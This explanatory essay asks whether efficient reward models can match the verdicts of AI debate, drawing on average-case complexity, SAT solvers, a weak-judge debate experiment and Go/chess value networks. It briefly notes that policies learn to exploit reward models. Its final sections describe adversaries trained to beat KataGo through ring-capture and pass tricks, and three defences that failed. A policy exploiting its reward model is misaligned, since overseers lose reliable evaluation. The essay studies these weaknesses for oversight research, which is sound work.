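Simpler yes-or-no questions about the same matrix may be easy. The permanent of a matrix of 0s and 1s counts the ways to assign *n* workers to *n* jobs they can do, but an efficient algorithm can decide whether any such assignment exists. *Average-Case Hardness of Parity Problems* (2025) points out that the reductions for counting problems depend on exact answers, so researchers cannot use them to show that the corresponding yes-or-no problems are hard on average.

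### From the permanent to PSPACE

The permanent has a random self-reduction, meaning one can answer any instance by answering random instances whose distribution depends only on the size of the original. Feigenbaum and Fortnow, in *On the Random-Self-Reducibility of Complete Sets*, describe a general way to obtain one, which they call the low-degree polynomial trick. Any function from *n* bits to one bit equals a polynomial of degree at most *n* when the inputs are 0 or 1. For "*x*₁ or *x*₂", the polynomial is *x*₁ + *x*₂ − *x*₁*x*₂. If the inputs can be any numbers modulo a prime larger than *n* + 1, the random-line method works for such a polynomial as it does for the permanent.

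The polynomial may have 2ⁿ terms, but if the original function is in PSPACE, computing the terms one at a time and adding them up takes only polynomial memory. Evaluating the polynomial is then also in PSPACE, so debate can settle claims about its values. Bogdanov and Trevisan report that worst-case and average-case hardness are equivalent for PSPACE as a class. So if PSPACE-complete problems have no polynomial-size circuits, then for some problem in PSPACE, perfect debaters would always reach the right verdict, but every polynomial-size reward model without a transcript would be wrong on a noticeable share of random inputs.

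Even so, some PSPACE-complete problems are easy on average. We can build one from any PSPACE-complete problem by putting 100 zeros in front of each input and making the answer "no" for every input that does not begin with 100 zeros. The new problem is still PSPACE-complete, because anyone who can solve it can solve the original. Yet an algorithm that always answers "no" is wrong on at most 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ random inputs, or about 1 in 10³⁰. The equivalence shows that PSPACE contains some problems that are hard on average, but researchers still have to study each PSPACE-complete problem with its own input distribution.

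### A barrier for NP-complete problems

No comparable reduction is known for NP-complete problems such as satisfiability. A random self-reduction is nonadaptive if all its queries are fixed before any are answered. Feigenbaum and Fortnow proved that NP-complete problems have no such reduction unless a widely held belief about complexity classes is false. The permanent's reduction is nonadaptive because its 21 matrices depend only on *M* and *X*.

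Suppose satisfiability had such a reduction. The queries for any formula of a given length would come from the same distribution, so a known proportion of them, say 40%, would be satisfiable. One person could then convince another that a formula has no satisfying setting:

1. The checker runs the reduction on the formula many times, with fresh random choices, and sends all the queries to the prover.
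2. The prover labels each query satisfiable or unsatisfiable, and supplies a satisfying setting for each one labelled satisfiable.
3. The checker tests those settings, confirms that the labels lead the reduction to the answer "unsatisfiable", and counts how many queries the prover labelled satisfiable.

The prover cannot pass off an unsatisfiable query as satisfiable, because it has no satisfying assignment to supply. It can only mislabel satisfiable queries as unsatisfiable. If the original formula is satisfiable, the prover has to mislabel at least one query in nearly every run to get the wrong result. The proportion labelled satisfiable then falls clearly below 40%, which the checker would detect.

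Unsatisfiability would then have short proofs, given the right proportions as extra information for each formula length. Theorists doubt that such proofs exist, because every question that a debate can settle in a fixed number of moves could then be settled in three. Bogdanov and Trevisan extended the result to all nonadaptive reductions that treat the evaluator as a black box, whatever the distribution of their queries. The proof requires every "yes" answer to have evidence that is easy to check. PSPACE problems presumably lack such evidence, so the result does not rule out the equivalence for PSPACE.

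A reduction for NP might still work if it used earlier answers to choose later queries, or examined the evaluator's code. In 1996 Miklós Ajtai showed that certain problems in NP about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are as hard on average as related lattice problems are in the worst case. But nobody has shown that those worst-case problems are NP-complete.

*The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity* (Goldberg, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a weaker connection that holds for all of NP. If some NP problems have no efficient randomised algorithm, then every efficient algorithm is often wrong on some samplable distribution of inputs. The distribution may depend on the algorithm, so questions that one reward model often gets wrong might be easy for another.

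Goldberg and colleagues study the polynomial hierarchy, which contains the problems that a debate can settle with some fixed number of moves. In the best result so far, Shuichi Hirahara showed that if every problem in the hierarchy is easy on average for all samplable distributions, then algorithms can solve each of them on every input in time 2^(*cn*/log *n*), for some constant *c*. For *n* = 1,000 and *c* = 1, this is about 2¹⁰⁰ steps instead of 2¹⁰⁰⁰, but the bound is still far from polynomial. Goldberg and colleagues prove that improving it to polynomial time is equivalent to solving a problem about estimating the length of the shortest fast program that prints a given string. They also show that no relativising proof can solve this problem. Worst-case and average-case hardness are known to coincide for debates whose length grows with the question, but it is still unknown whether they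 coincide for debates of any fixed length.

### Impagliazzo's five worlds

Impagliazzo's *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* (1995) describes five possible worlds, each consistent with what theorists can prove about NP. The worlds differ partly in whether there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse on random outputs.

| World | Problems in NP | Cryptography |
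|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | Efficient algorithms solve all of them | Impossible |
| Heuristica | Some are hard in the worst case, but all are easy on average | Impossible |
| Pessiland | Some are hard on average, but one-way functions do not exist | Impossible |
| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist | Possible only between people who already share a secret key |
| Cryptomania | Public-key cryptography also exists | Possible between strangers |

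In Algorithmica, an efficient model could reproduce the verdicts of every debate with a fixed number of moves. In Heuristica, an efficient model could correctly judge almost all NP claims from any samplable source. Heuristica would be the best case for a developer who accepts that P and NP differ. In Pessiland, as *Impagliazzo's Five Worlds* (2004) explains, people could easily create hard problems, but not ones to which they knew the solution.

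Long debates can decide PSPACE problems, and some of these are hard on average even in Heuristica, where every NP problem is easy on average but some have no algorithm that is efficient in the worst case. Since NP is part of PSPACE, some PSPACE problems are also hard in the worst case. Worst-case and average-case hardness are equivalent for PSPACE, so some of its problems are hard on average too.

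Bogdanov and Trevisan believe that one-way functions exist, which would place the real world in Minicrypt or Cryptomania. Some samplable questions in NP would then be hard on average. The definition of a one-way function guarantees hardness for only one kind of question, finding an input that produces a given output.

### A distribution on which every algorithm meets its worst case

The universal distribution gives more weight to inputs that are simpler to describe. It assigns a string *x* a probability proportional to 2^(−*K*(*x*)), where *K*(*x*) is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints *x*. A string whose shortest program has 20 bits is therefore about a thousand times as likely as one whose shortest program has 30.

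Li and Vitanyi (1992), in *Average case complexity under the universal distribution equals worst-case complexity*, prove that any algorithm's average running time under the universal distribution is within a constant factor of its worst-case time. Quicksort, a common sorting method, takes about *n* log *n* steps on a randomly ordered list but about *n*² on one that is already sorted. The universal distribution gives sorted lists high probability because they are easy to describe, so quicksort's average rises to about *n*².

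If an efficient algorithm is wrong on some input of length *n*, a short program can find the first such input by trying every input in order. For *n* = 1,000, specifying *n* takes about 17 bits, which gives that input a probability of about 1 in 100,000 under the universal distribution, multiplied by a constant that depends on the algorithm. Bogdanov and Trevisan use this argument to show that an efficient algorithm with an error rate of at most 1/*n*³ on this distribution can be wrong on only finitely many inputs.

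Li and Vitanyi suggest that the distribution is realistic. If a computable process *P* produces the inputs, then for 99% of them, the probability under *P* is at least a hundredth of the universal probability. The probability under *P* is also never more than 2^(*K*(*P*)) times the universal probability, where *K*(*P*) is the length of the shortest program for *P*. They conclude that someone who knows only that the process is computable should prefer the universal distribution to the uniform one, and that worst-case complexity matters in practice. Real lists are often nearly sorted, which is why programmers avoid the simplest version of Quicksort.

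The constants weaken this argument for reward models. A program that describes the source of people's questions would have to capture a great deal about language and the world. If it were a million bits long, the two probabilities could differ by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. Describing a reward model's first mistake also requires describing the model or a way to train it, which reduces the probability of that input by a similarly large factor. A theorem about a fixed algorithm and growing inputs can ignore such factors, but they matter for a large network and questions of ordinary length.

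The argument also holds in only one direction. An algorithm that does well on the universal distribution does well on every computable distribution, up to a constant, but one that does badly on it may still do well on a particular distribution, as Quicksort does on randomly ordered lists.

Finding the first mistake can also take an exhaustive search through 2ⁿ inputs, which no user or policy has time for. Li and Vitanyi ended by asking whether a distribution computable in polynomial time could have a similar effect on efficient algorithms. *Time-Bounded Universal Distributions* (Antunes and Fortnow, 2005) studies versions of the universal distribution that count only programs that finish within a polynomial time limit. Under a hardness assumption, it proves that for every samplable distribution, one of these versions gives each string at least as much probability, up to a polynomial factor.

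In these versions, a string loses weight if its short description takes a long time to carry out. Strings whose shortest fast program is at least *d* bits longer than their shortest program have a combined weight of at most 2⁻ᵈ. With *d* = 50, this is less than 1 in 10¹⁵. An algorithm's first mistake has a short description, but the obvious way to carry it out is the exhaustive search, so the original proof no longer gives the mistake a high probability. Heuristica differs from the worlds below it in the table in whether efficient processes can produce enough hard NP inputs in some other way.

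### What a proof about everyday questions would need

Levin's theory includes a method for transferring hardness from one distribution to another. Suppose random matrices are hard for every efficient evaluator of permanents. Proving that a second distribution of questions is also hard requires an efficient way to rewrite each matrix as one of those questions with the same answer. In addition, no question may come up in the rewritten sample more than *n*ᶜ times as often as it does in the second distribution, for some fixed *c*. Otherwise, the hard matrices could all be rewritten as questions that almost never arise.

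People who expect reward models to fail on everyday questions cannot yet supply such a proof. Suppose developers want to score answers to questions about legal contracts. It might be possible to rewrite a random matrix as a contract, but the result would not resemble any contract a lawyer has drafted, so the frequency condition would fail. Bogdanov and Trevisan call applying the theory to natural problems with natural distributions an outstanding open question. They report that even for random satisfiability formulas, which researchers have studied intensively, no one has proved the hardness that theorists believe exists.

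For permanents and for some problems in PSPACE, a worst-case hardness bound also rules out good performance on random inputs. People who expect reward models to succeed therefore cannot dismiss every such bound as applying only to unusual inputs. The absence of a hardness proof for everyday questions is not evidence that they are easy, and only an efficient method that answers them correctly would show that they are.

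## The argument that typical questions are tractable

People who expect efficient reward models to work can accept every hardness theorem. Their argument is that the theorems describe questions a reward model will rarely see:

1. The worst-case bound implies only that a small reward model fails on some inputs.
2. Real questions come from structured sources, such as people's work or the natural world, which produce only a tiny fraction of all possible strings.
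3. Learning can exploit that structure.
4. A reward model needs to be right only on the questions and answers it has to score.

The first statement follows from the definition of worst-case hardness. The others are claims about the world, and need evidence.

### Complexity arguments against capable AI

The same dispute has arisen over AI in general. The writer Ramez Naam argued that runaway AI progress is unlikely because most interesting problems, such as molecular simulation and some cases of protein folding, get disproportionately harder as they grow. Gwern replies in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that such arguments are usually about the computation needed to solve every instance exactly, which practical users rarely need to do. The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, is NP-hard. Yet people have found the shortest route through 85,900 cities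 and, by 2007, a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible.

Only part of this reply carries over to reward models. A delivery company loses almost nothing by driving 0.05% too far, but a verdict is either right or wrong. Suppose a policy claims that the 1,904,711 cities have a route shorter than some length *L*. The known route proves the claim if *L* is greater than that route's length, and the lower bound on the shortest route disproves it if *L* is more than about 0.05% below that length. Neither settles the claim if *L* falls in between. The same difficulty arises when a reward model has to compare two nearly equal outputs.

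Gwern also suggests changing the problem to suit the machine, as warehouse owners do when they paint lines on the floor for robots. Developers can likewise change a policy's outputs to suit the verifier. Elasky and colleagues cite 2024 work by Kirchner and colleagues, who trained models to write solutions that a small verifier could evaluate.

A problem's complexity class is still a reasonable first guess at its difficulty. Sorting is easy both in theory and in practice, and simulating quantum systems is hard in both. So it would be a mistake to ignore complexity classes just because they describe the worst case.

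A claimed proof about machine learning illustrates the opposite mistake. In 2024 Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues argued that learning human-like behaviour from data is intractable. In their model, a learner draws examples of situations and human responses from a distribution *D*, and must find a program of limited length that predicts the responses noticeably better than chance. Their proof relies on the known hardness of distinguishing data that some short program predicts perfectly from data that no short program predicts noticeably better than chance. A learner that worked on every samplable distribution could tell the two apart, because it would find a good program only in the first case.

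Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that *D* means the distribution of human behaviour at the start of the proof but an arbitrary samplable distribution by the end. The same reasoning would make it intractable to learn whether an image's average brightness is below 128 on a 0–255 scale, though this task is trivial. The proof establishes only that every learner fails on some distribution, and theorists have long known that some easily computed functions are not learnable. Guerzhoy adds that he has not shown human behaviour to be learnable either.

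A proof that reward models cannot learn debate's verdicts would need a mathematical description of the questions developers use, and nobody has one. For the same reason, people who expect reward models to succeed rely on experience with other hard problems.

### Formulas from industry

The best-documented example is satisfiability. Engineers translate questions about chips, software and schedules into logical formulas and give them to programs called SAT solvers. Each formula is a list of clauses, and at least one condition in each clause must hold. Gwern mentions planning problems with millions of variables and clauses.

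Most leading solvers use a method called conflict-driven clause learning. The solver sets one variable, works out which other values this forces, and carries on until it reaches a solution or a contradiction. After a contradiction, it finds a combination of settings that caused it, adds a clause forbidding that combination, and undoes some of its earlier choices. One new clause can rule out an enormous number of combinations that the solver has not tried.

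*The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winning single-processor solver settled 327 of 400 formulas (82%) within the limit of 5,000 seconds per formula. The organisers look for challenging formulas, so success rates on everyday formulas are probably higher.

A formula's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to solve. Some formulas with only a few hundred variables have been too hard for every available solver, and small random formulas can be hard for solvers that handle industrial ones with millions of variables. *Relating Complexity-theoretic Parameters with SAT Solver Performance* (2017) likewise describes competition formulas that are much smaller than industrial ones but often very hard. A formula's difficulty therefore depends heavily on its source, as the argument for tractability requires.

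Researchers have had less success explaining why industrial formulas are easy. According to *Community Structure in Industrial SAT Instances* (2016), most of them have a scale-free structure, in which a few variables appear in very many clauses and most appear in few. Many also have community structure, meaning their variables form groups with many clauses within each group and few between groups. Formulas with more community structure tend to take less time to solve, but the correlation is only moderate. In *On the Hardness of SAT with Community Structure*, Mull, Fremont and Seshia (2016) proved that satisfiability remains NP-hard for formulas with good community structure. Random formulas generated to have that structure can also be hard, so Mull and colleagues suggested that industrial formulas have some other helpful property that the random ones lack.

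Engineers can show that a batch of formulas is tractable by running a solver on it, but they cannot reliably predict this. Developers of reward models have a similar problem, since no known test would certify a new set of questions as easy.

Extra computation does not remove the hard remainder. SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a news post by a research group in Karlsruhe, gives these results from the 2026 competition:

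| Processor cores | Time limit for each formula | Maximum processor time | Formulas the winner solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 s | 5,000 core-seconds | 276 |
| 32 | 1,000 s | 32,000 core-seconds | 300 |
| 800 | 200 s | 160,000 core-seconds | 301 |

If the tracks used the same formulas, the last fivefold increase in processor time added one solution.

Users can also check a SAT solver's answers. For a satisfiable formula, the solver supplies a variable assignment that anyone can check, and for an unsatisfiable one, the SAT competition requires a proof that a separate program can check. If the solver runs out of time, the user knows that the question is still open. A SAT solver with a time limit is therefore an errorless heuristic, whereas users of a reward model cannot tell which outputs are in the hard tail.

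### Formulas with two players

The problem most similar to debate is the PSPACE-complete problem described earlier, deciding whether a quantified formula such as ∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … is true. In the usual encoding, the clauses list the positions in which the "for every" player wins, and the "there exists" player tries to avoid all of them (AIhub, 2022). Engineers can use such formulas to verify hardware, or to build programs that must respond correctly to anything their environment does.

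Some solvers for quantified formulas work much like a debate. For a formula with one exchange, ∃*x* ∀*y*, they run two SAT solvers against each other:

1. The first solver proposes a value of *x*.
2. The second looks for a *y* that defeats it. If there is none, the formula is true.
3. Otherwise, the first solver looks for a new *x* that survives every *y* found so far. If there is none, the formula is false.
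4. The solvers repeat steps 2 and 3 until one of them fails.

The method is fast when a few replies are enough to defeat every bad proposal, but in the worst case the number of replies needed grows exponentially.

These solvers have improved considerably but, unlike SAT solvers, are not yet widely used in industry. *The QBF Gallery 2026* (Peyrer and Pulina, 2026) describes the field's latest evaluation, which has three main tracks and another for newly crafted families of formulas. The paper still examines how performance varies between families and how much it depends on memory and on simplifying formulas beforehand.

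Quantified-formula solvers have a weaker record than satisfiability solvers, which is a reason not to generalise from satisfiability to PSPACE. This reason is not decisive, because developers began serious work on quantified-formula solvers later and practical demand for them has been smaller. Developers of reward models may also not need all of PSPACE, since the debates they run are short. A claim followed by one critique corresponds to a formula with a single exchange, and deciding such formulas is in Σ₂P.

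### What AlphaFold learned

SAT solvers exploit structure through search rules that people wrote, but a reward model would have to learn the structure from examples. Lechner and colleagues argue that any AI system that appears to solve NP-hard problems has probably learned such structure. They rely on the extended Church–Turing thesis, the hypothesis that a Turing machine, possibly a quantum one, can efficiently simulate any physically possible computer. If, as most theorists believe, such machines cannot efficiently solve the worst cases of NP-hard problems, the thesis implies that no AI system can either.

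Lechner and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. Finding the lowest-energy shape of an arbitrary sequence is NP-hard in standard models. They conclude that AlphaFold probably succeeds because it has learned something about the distribution of proteins that occur in nature.

This conclusion is plausible, but they reach it by elimination, without examining what AlphaFold learned. Proteins may also be an unusually favourable case. A living cell typically folds a protein within minutes, so the thesis implies that the process can be simulated efficiently. Natural proteins therefore cannot be worst cases for predicting the shape they take. Contracts that lawyers draft have perhaps passed a similar filter, because at least one person had to understand them, but an AI system's research plan may not have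 passed any.

Learning also depends on how well the model suits its data. According to Guerzhoy, the "no free lunch" theorems imply that no model is best on arbitrary problems, although a good model exists for any given computable function. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across a whole image, suit natural images especially well, and this helped researchers solve the ImageNet image-classification task. Transformers may or may not suit debate verdicts equally well. Lechner and colleagues study how many mistakes a learner makes before it learns these verdicts, and find cases in which a few errors by the judge cause many more by the learner.

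### What a label costs

Every verdict in a training set came from a procedure that someone ran to completion, which limits how hard the verdict can have been to compute. An honest debater using the method described earlier would need about 10³⁰ steps to count the primes below 2²⁰⁰. At 10¹⁸ steps a second, this would take more than 30,000 years, so no training set contains a verdict that required that much computation.

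If one label takes *T* steps to produce, a circuit with not much more than *T* gates can produce the same label. The circuit runs the critic and the judge with their weights built in and their random choices fixed. The computation used to train them does not count towards *T*, because its results are already in the weights. The circuit is therefore an efficient and exact copy of the labelling procedure, and the practical question is how much smaller than *T* a good copy can be.

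Suppose the critic and the judge each have 100 billion parameters and together read and write 10,000 tokens (words or word fragments). At about 200 billion operations per token, producing the label takes 2 × 10¹⁵ operations. A reward model with 10 billion parameters that reads a question and answer of 1,000 tokens uses 2 × 10¹³. It has to reproduce the label with a hundredth of the computation. A proof that P differs from PSPACE would not settle whether it can.

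Even if a verdict takes a limited number of steps to compute, there may be no shortcut. The time hierarchy theorem, from the 1960s, implies that some problems have an algorithm that takes about *n*³ steps but none that solves every instance in *n*² steps. Some computations seem to have no shortcut even on typical inputs. Suppose an overseer applied a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input, to each question a million times and approved the answer if the last bit was 1. Nobody knows how to predict these verdicts without repeating nearly all the work. Guerzhoy uses hash functions as an example of a process that a model could not learn from data, but notes that nobody has shown that such processes arise naturally in human behaviour. Debates about contracts or computer programs are also unlikely to resemble such processes.

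Guerzhoy suggests that models may learn a computation more easily if the training data include the intermediate steps a person wrote down. Debate transcripts contain such steps, so developers could train a reward model to predict the critique as well as the verdict, even if the model later receives only the question and the answer.

A drawback of the bounded-cost argument is that it replaces the perfect debaters in the theorems with the ones developers have. When real debaters cannot work out the answer, the judge still returns a verdict, and an efficient reward model may copy that verdict accurately even though it is wrong.

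### An experiment with weak judges

Elasky and colleagues measured how accurate such labels are when the judge is weaker than the debaters. They used 976 competitive-programming problems from CodeContests+ and the 120 logic puzzles in ARC-AGI-2's evaluation set. One copy of a stronger model, the proposer, wrote a solution. Another copy, the critic, saw the problem and the solution and decided whether to agree. Both then argued for their positions over two rounds, and the weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the baseline, called consultancy, the proposer argued for its solution without a critic.

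The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the verdicts "correct" and "incorrect". The F1 for a verdict is 2*a*/(2*a* + *b* + *c*), where *a* is the number of times the judge gave that verdict correctly, *b* the number of times it gave it wrongly, and *c* the number of times it should have given it but did not. If 70% of the solutions are right, a judge that approves all of them has an accuracy of 70% but a macro-F1 of only 41%, because its F1 for "incorrect" is zero.

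| Task | Debater | Judge | Problems the debater solves alone | Problems the judge solves alone | Change in macro-F1 from consultancy to debate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
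| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |

The three large gains were statistically significant, though the first fell to 7.3 points with a simpler judge prompt. On these pairings, debate reduced judges' rate of approving wrong solutions by 7.3 to 10 points, while their rate of rejecting correct ones stayed about the same.

Debate helped when the critic was better than the unaided judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairings without a gain, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judges did less checking when a critic was present. Among the correct verdicts the researchers reviewed, the gpt-oss judge had checked the solution itself in 67–82% of those reached without a critic, but in only 16–31% of those reached with one. Elasky and colleagues treat this explanation as a hypothesis because they had only five pairings.

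The results suggest that the computation a reward model has to reproduce can be fairly short. On the successful pairings, removing the later speeches changed at most 6% of the verdicts, so a label needs only an answer, one critique and a judgement. Judges that saw the critic's position also came within 3 points of the critic's macro-F1. The critic had formed that position from the problem and the proposed solution, which are the inputs a reward model receives without a transcript. For these tasks, one call to a capable model may therefore give verdicts as good as debate's. However, the critic and judge could have made different mistakes even where their scores were equal. The critic was also the larger model, and the smaller judge did worse on its own, so a small reward model could lose some of the benefit. Elasky and colleagues did not train one.

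The debater models were right 76–91% of the time when they checked solutions, compared with 60–74% when they solved the problems. This comparison overstates their skill at checking, since a checker that approved everything would also be right on roughly 60–74% of the solutions. Their 9–24% error rate when checking is far higher than the worst-case bound requires. Better models could remove many of these errors without coming near the limits set by complexity theory.

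### Questions with known answers

Researchers can measure accuracy only on questions with known answers, and these may be easier than the rest. Elasky and colleagues chose code and logic because programs can check the solutions. They hope to use debate for research ideas, experimental design and long-term planning, where mistakes may be scattered or hidden, but describe its success there as a hypothesis.

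This selection could have a large effect. Suppose 20% of the questions given to a reward model have known answers, and the model is right on 91% of those. Its overall accuracy could be anywhere from 18%, if it is wrong on all the other questions, to 98%, if it is right on all of them.

However, a question with a known answer can still be hard. The author of a puzzle can know the solution because they chose it first, just as someone who multiplies two large primes knows the factors of the product. Elasky and colleagues picked the hardest suitable problems they could find, and Gemini 3 Flash, working alone, solved only 12.5% of the logic puzzles. Researchers could make harder tests by choosing the solutions first, but the questions, unlike open-ended ones, would still have definite answers known to their author.

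The objection is weaker when developers only want to check whether a reward model reproduces debate's verdicts, because this requires no known answers. They can draw a random sample of the policy's questions and answers, run a debate on each, and count how often the reward model disagrees. If it agrees on all of 1,000 independent samples, they can be 95% confident that it disagrees on fewer than about 0.3% of cases from the same source. The test would work for research plans as well as logic puzzles, but it would not show whether the debates reached the truth.

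The estimate also applies only while the source stays the same. Gwern notes that Quicksort is usually fast, but an attacker who can choose its inputs can force its worst case. Training a policy on a reward model's scores also changes the reward model's inputs, because the policy learns to produce whatever scores highly.

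## A test case in Go and chess

Many Go and chess programs contain a network that estimates who will win from a given position. Like a reward model without a transcript, the network gives a quick verdict on a question that only an enormous search could settle for certain. Researchers have measured how well such networks do in ordinary games and against opponents trained to beat them.

### Hard games on finite boards

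Around 1980, complexity theorists proved that when Go and chess are generalised to boards of any size, deciding who can win from a given position is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE. In effect, the proofs turn a quantified formula into a position where the players' moves set the variables in turn, and the first player can force a win exactly when the formula is true. A polynomial limit on the number of moves keeps the problem in PSPACE. Without one, games can last exponentially long, and both chess and Go under Japanese rules are at least as hard as every problem in EXP.

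These results don't apply to the boards people use. A 19 × 19 Go board has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, and a finite table could list the winner of each, though nobody could ever build such a table.

Researchers can still measure how difficulty grows with board size. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 networks to play Hex, where each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Generalised Hex is PSPACE-complete. On boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, the training computation needed for perfect play rose about sevenfold with each added row and column. Training for the 9 × 9 board took just under three hours on a single graphics card. At that rate, an 11 × 11 board would take six days and a 19 × 19 board nearly 100,000 years.

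Theorists would expect exponential growth from a PSPACE-complete problem. However, Jones used one training method on small boards, and relied on match results to judge how close the networks were to perfect play, without checking every position.

### Training a network to predict a search

Irving and colleagues describe AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself, as a debate in which the rules of Go replace the human judge. If AlphaZero proposes a move, a novice cannot tell whether it is good. But a second copy can show the best reply, the first can answer it, and so on until the game ends. The novice then only has to see who has the higher score.

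Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe the training method for AlphaGo Zero, an earlier program that played only Go:

1. The network reads a position and produces a probability *p* for each move and a value *v*, its estimate of who will win.
2. A search explores 1,600 continuations, using the network to choose which to follow and to evaluate the positions it reaches. The result is a new set of move probabilities, π, which are usually much better than *p*.
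3. The program plays both sides of a game with moves chosen by search. The rules determine the winner, *z*, which is +1 or −1.
4. Training adjusts the network to bring *p* closer to π and *v* closer to *z*, and the next round of games uses the improved network.

Apart from a small penalty on large weights, the quantity that training minimises is

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π log *p*,

where the sum runs over the possible moves. The first term is the error in predicting the winner, and the second is large when the network gives little probability to moves the search prefers.

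The search resembles amplification, and the value *v* resembles a reward model's score. The training label for *v*, *z*, is only the winner of a game between two copies of the program, both of which may have missed the best moves. Debate verdicts have the same flaw, since imperfect debaters may both miss the best arguments.

### How well the networks play without search

Removing the search shows how much of the program's skill the network has learned. In the Elo system, a player rated 200 points above an opponent wins about 75% of their games. The chess ratings below come from one tournament and are not comparable with the Go ratings.

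| Network | Game | Rating without search | Rating with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | Go | 3,055 | 5,185 |
| AlphaZero (value network) | Chess | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero (value network) | Chess | 2,418 | 2,858 |
| Transformer trained to imitate Stockfish | Chess | 2,299 | 2,711 (Stockfish itself) |

AlphaGo Zero's network alone was almost as strong as the 3,144-rated program that beat the European Go champion in 2015. But it was rated 2,130 points below the full AlphaGo Zero program. Taken literally, that gap means the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program.

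The transformer in the last row is the closest to a reward model trained on recorded verdicts. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish, the strongest chess engine, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion labels and took about 8,900 processor-days. They then trained a 270-million-parameter network to predict the labels. Almost every new game soon reaches positions that are not in the training data, so the network could not have played well from memory.

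The network solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, compared with 99.8% for Stockfish. That is a good result for a network that does no search, but it failed about 460 puzzles, compared with about 20 for Stockfish.

On Lichess, the network earned a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 against people but only 2,299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest several possible reasons. Ratings from the two groups of players may be hard to compare, and people tend to resign lost positions while programs play on. Programs may also be better at punishing the network's occasional tactical mistakes.

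The network had some help from Stockfish in these games. It could switch aimlessly between winning plans in won positions, so when its five best moves all seemed more than 99% certain to win, the researchers had Stockfish confirm this and choose among them.

Ruoss and colleagues do not know whether a larger network would close the gap to Stockfish. Part of the gap comes from the network's design. They report that the chess-specific transformers in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero Team, 2024) play better than their network at a similar size and use less computation.

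More training can also replace search. In Jones's experiments on 9 × 9 Hex, ten times as much training computation reduced the computation needed to play at the same strength by a factor of about fifteen, until no search remained. At this rate, a developer could eliminate a 512-position search by training for about 200 times as long. Jones's explanation is that search has to find a good move in only one position, whereas training has to improve play across all of them. These results measure average strength against ordinary opponents, so they do not show that training fixes the same mistakes as search.

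### An opponent trained to beat KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for such mistakes in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. KataGo learns much as AlphaGo Zero did. They estimate that it plays like a weak professional without search and is superhuman once it searches more than 128 positions per move.

They trained an adversary by having it play against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. The first version, trained with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo, won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. After the researchers added a rule against early passing, the adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

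When they repeated the training against the patched program, the new adversary found a different weakness. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The adversary induces KataGo to build a large group in the shape of a ring, then surrounds and captures it. KataGo usually puts its own chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The new adversary also beat KataGo without the patch:

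| Positions KataGo searches per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

The last figure comes from only 50 games, so it could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 84%. But a search of 10 million positions takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware, so extra search is not a practical defence.

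Training this adversary took 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, and less than 2% as many games. The adversary loses to amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from its games and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

Elo ratings would not have revealed this weakness, because they are based on the assumption that a player who beats strong opponents will also beat weak ones. Years of public use did not reveal it either. Professionals had been practising with KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before.

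### Three attempts at a defence

In December 2022, KataGo's developer changed its training so that a small share of games started from positions with ring-shaped groups. The updated program stopped losing to the original adversary. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two of their own by training new adversaries against each defended program. The win rates below are for KataGo-style programs that searched 65,536 positions per move.

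| Defence | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, as of May 2024 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training against successive adversaries | 42% |
| Replacing the convolutional network with a transformer | 78% |

All three adversaries still captured ring-shaped groups, though the shape of the ring or the stones inside it varied. Another adversary used an unrelated trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and the rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. This adversary won 91% of games against a December 2023 version of KataGo that searched 512 positions per move.

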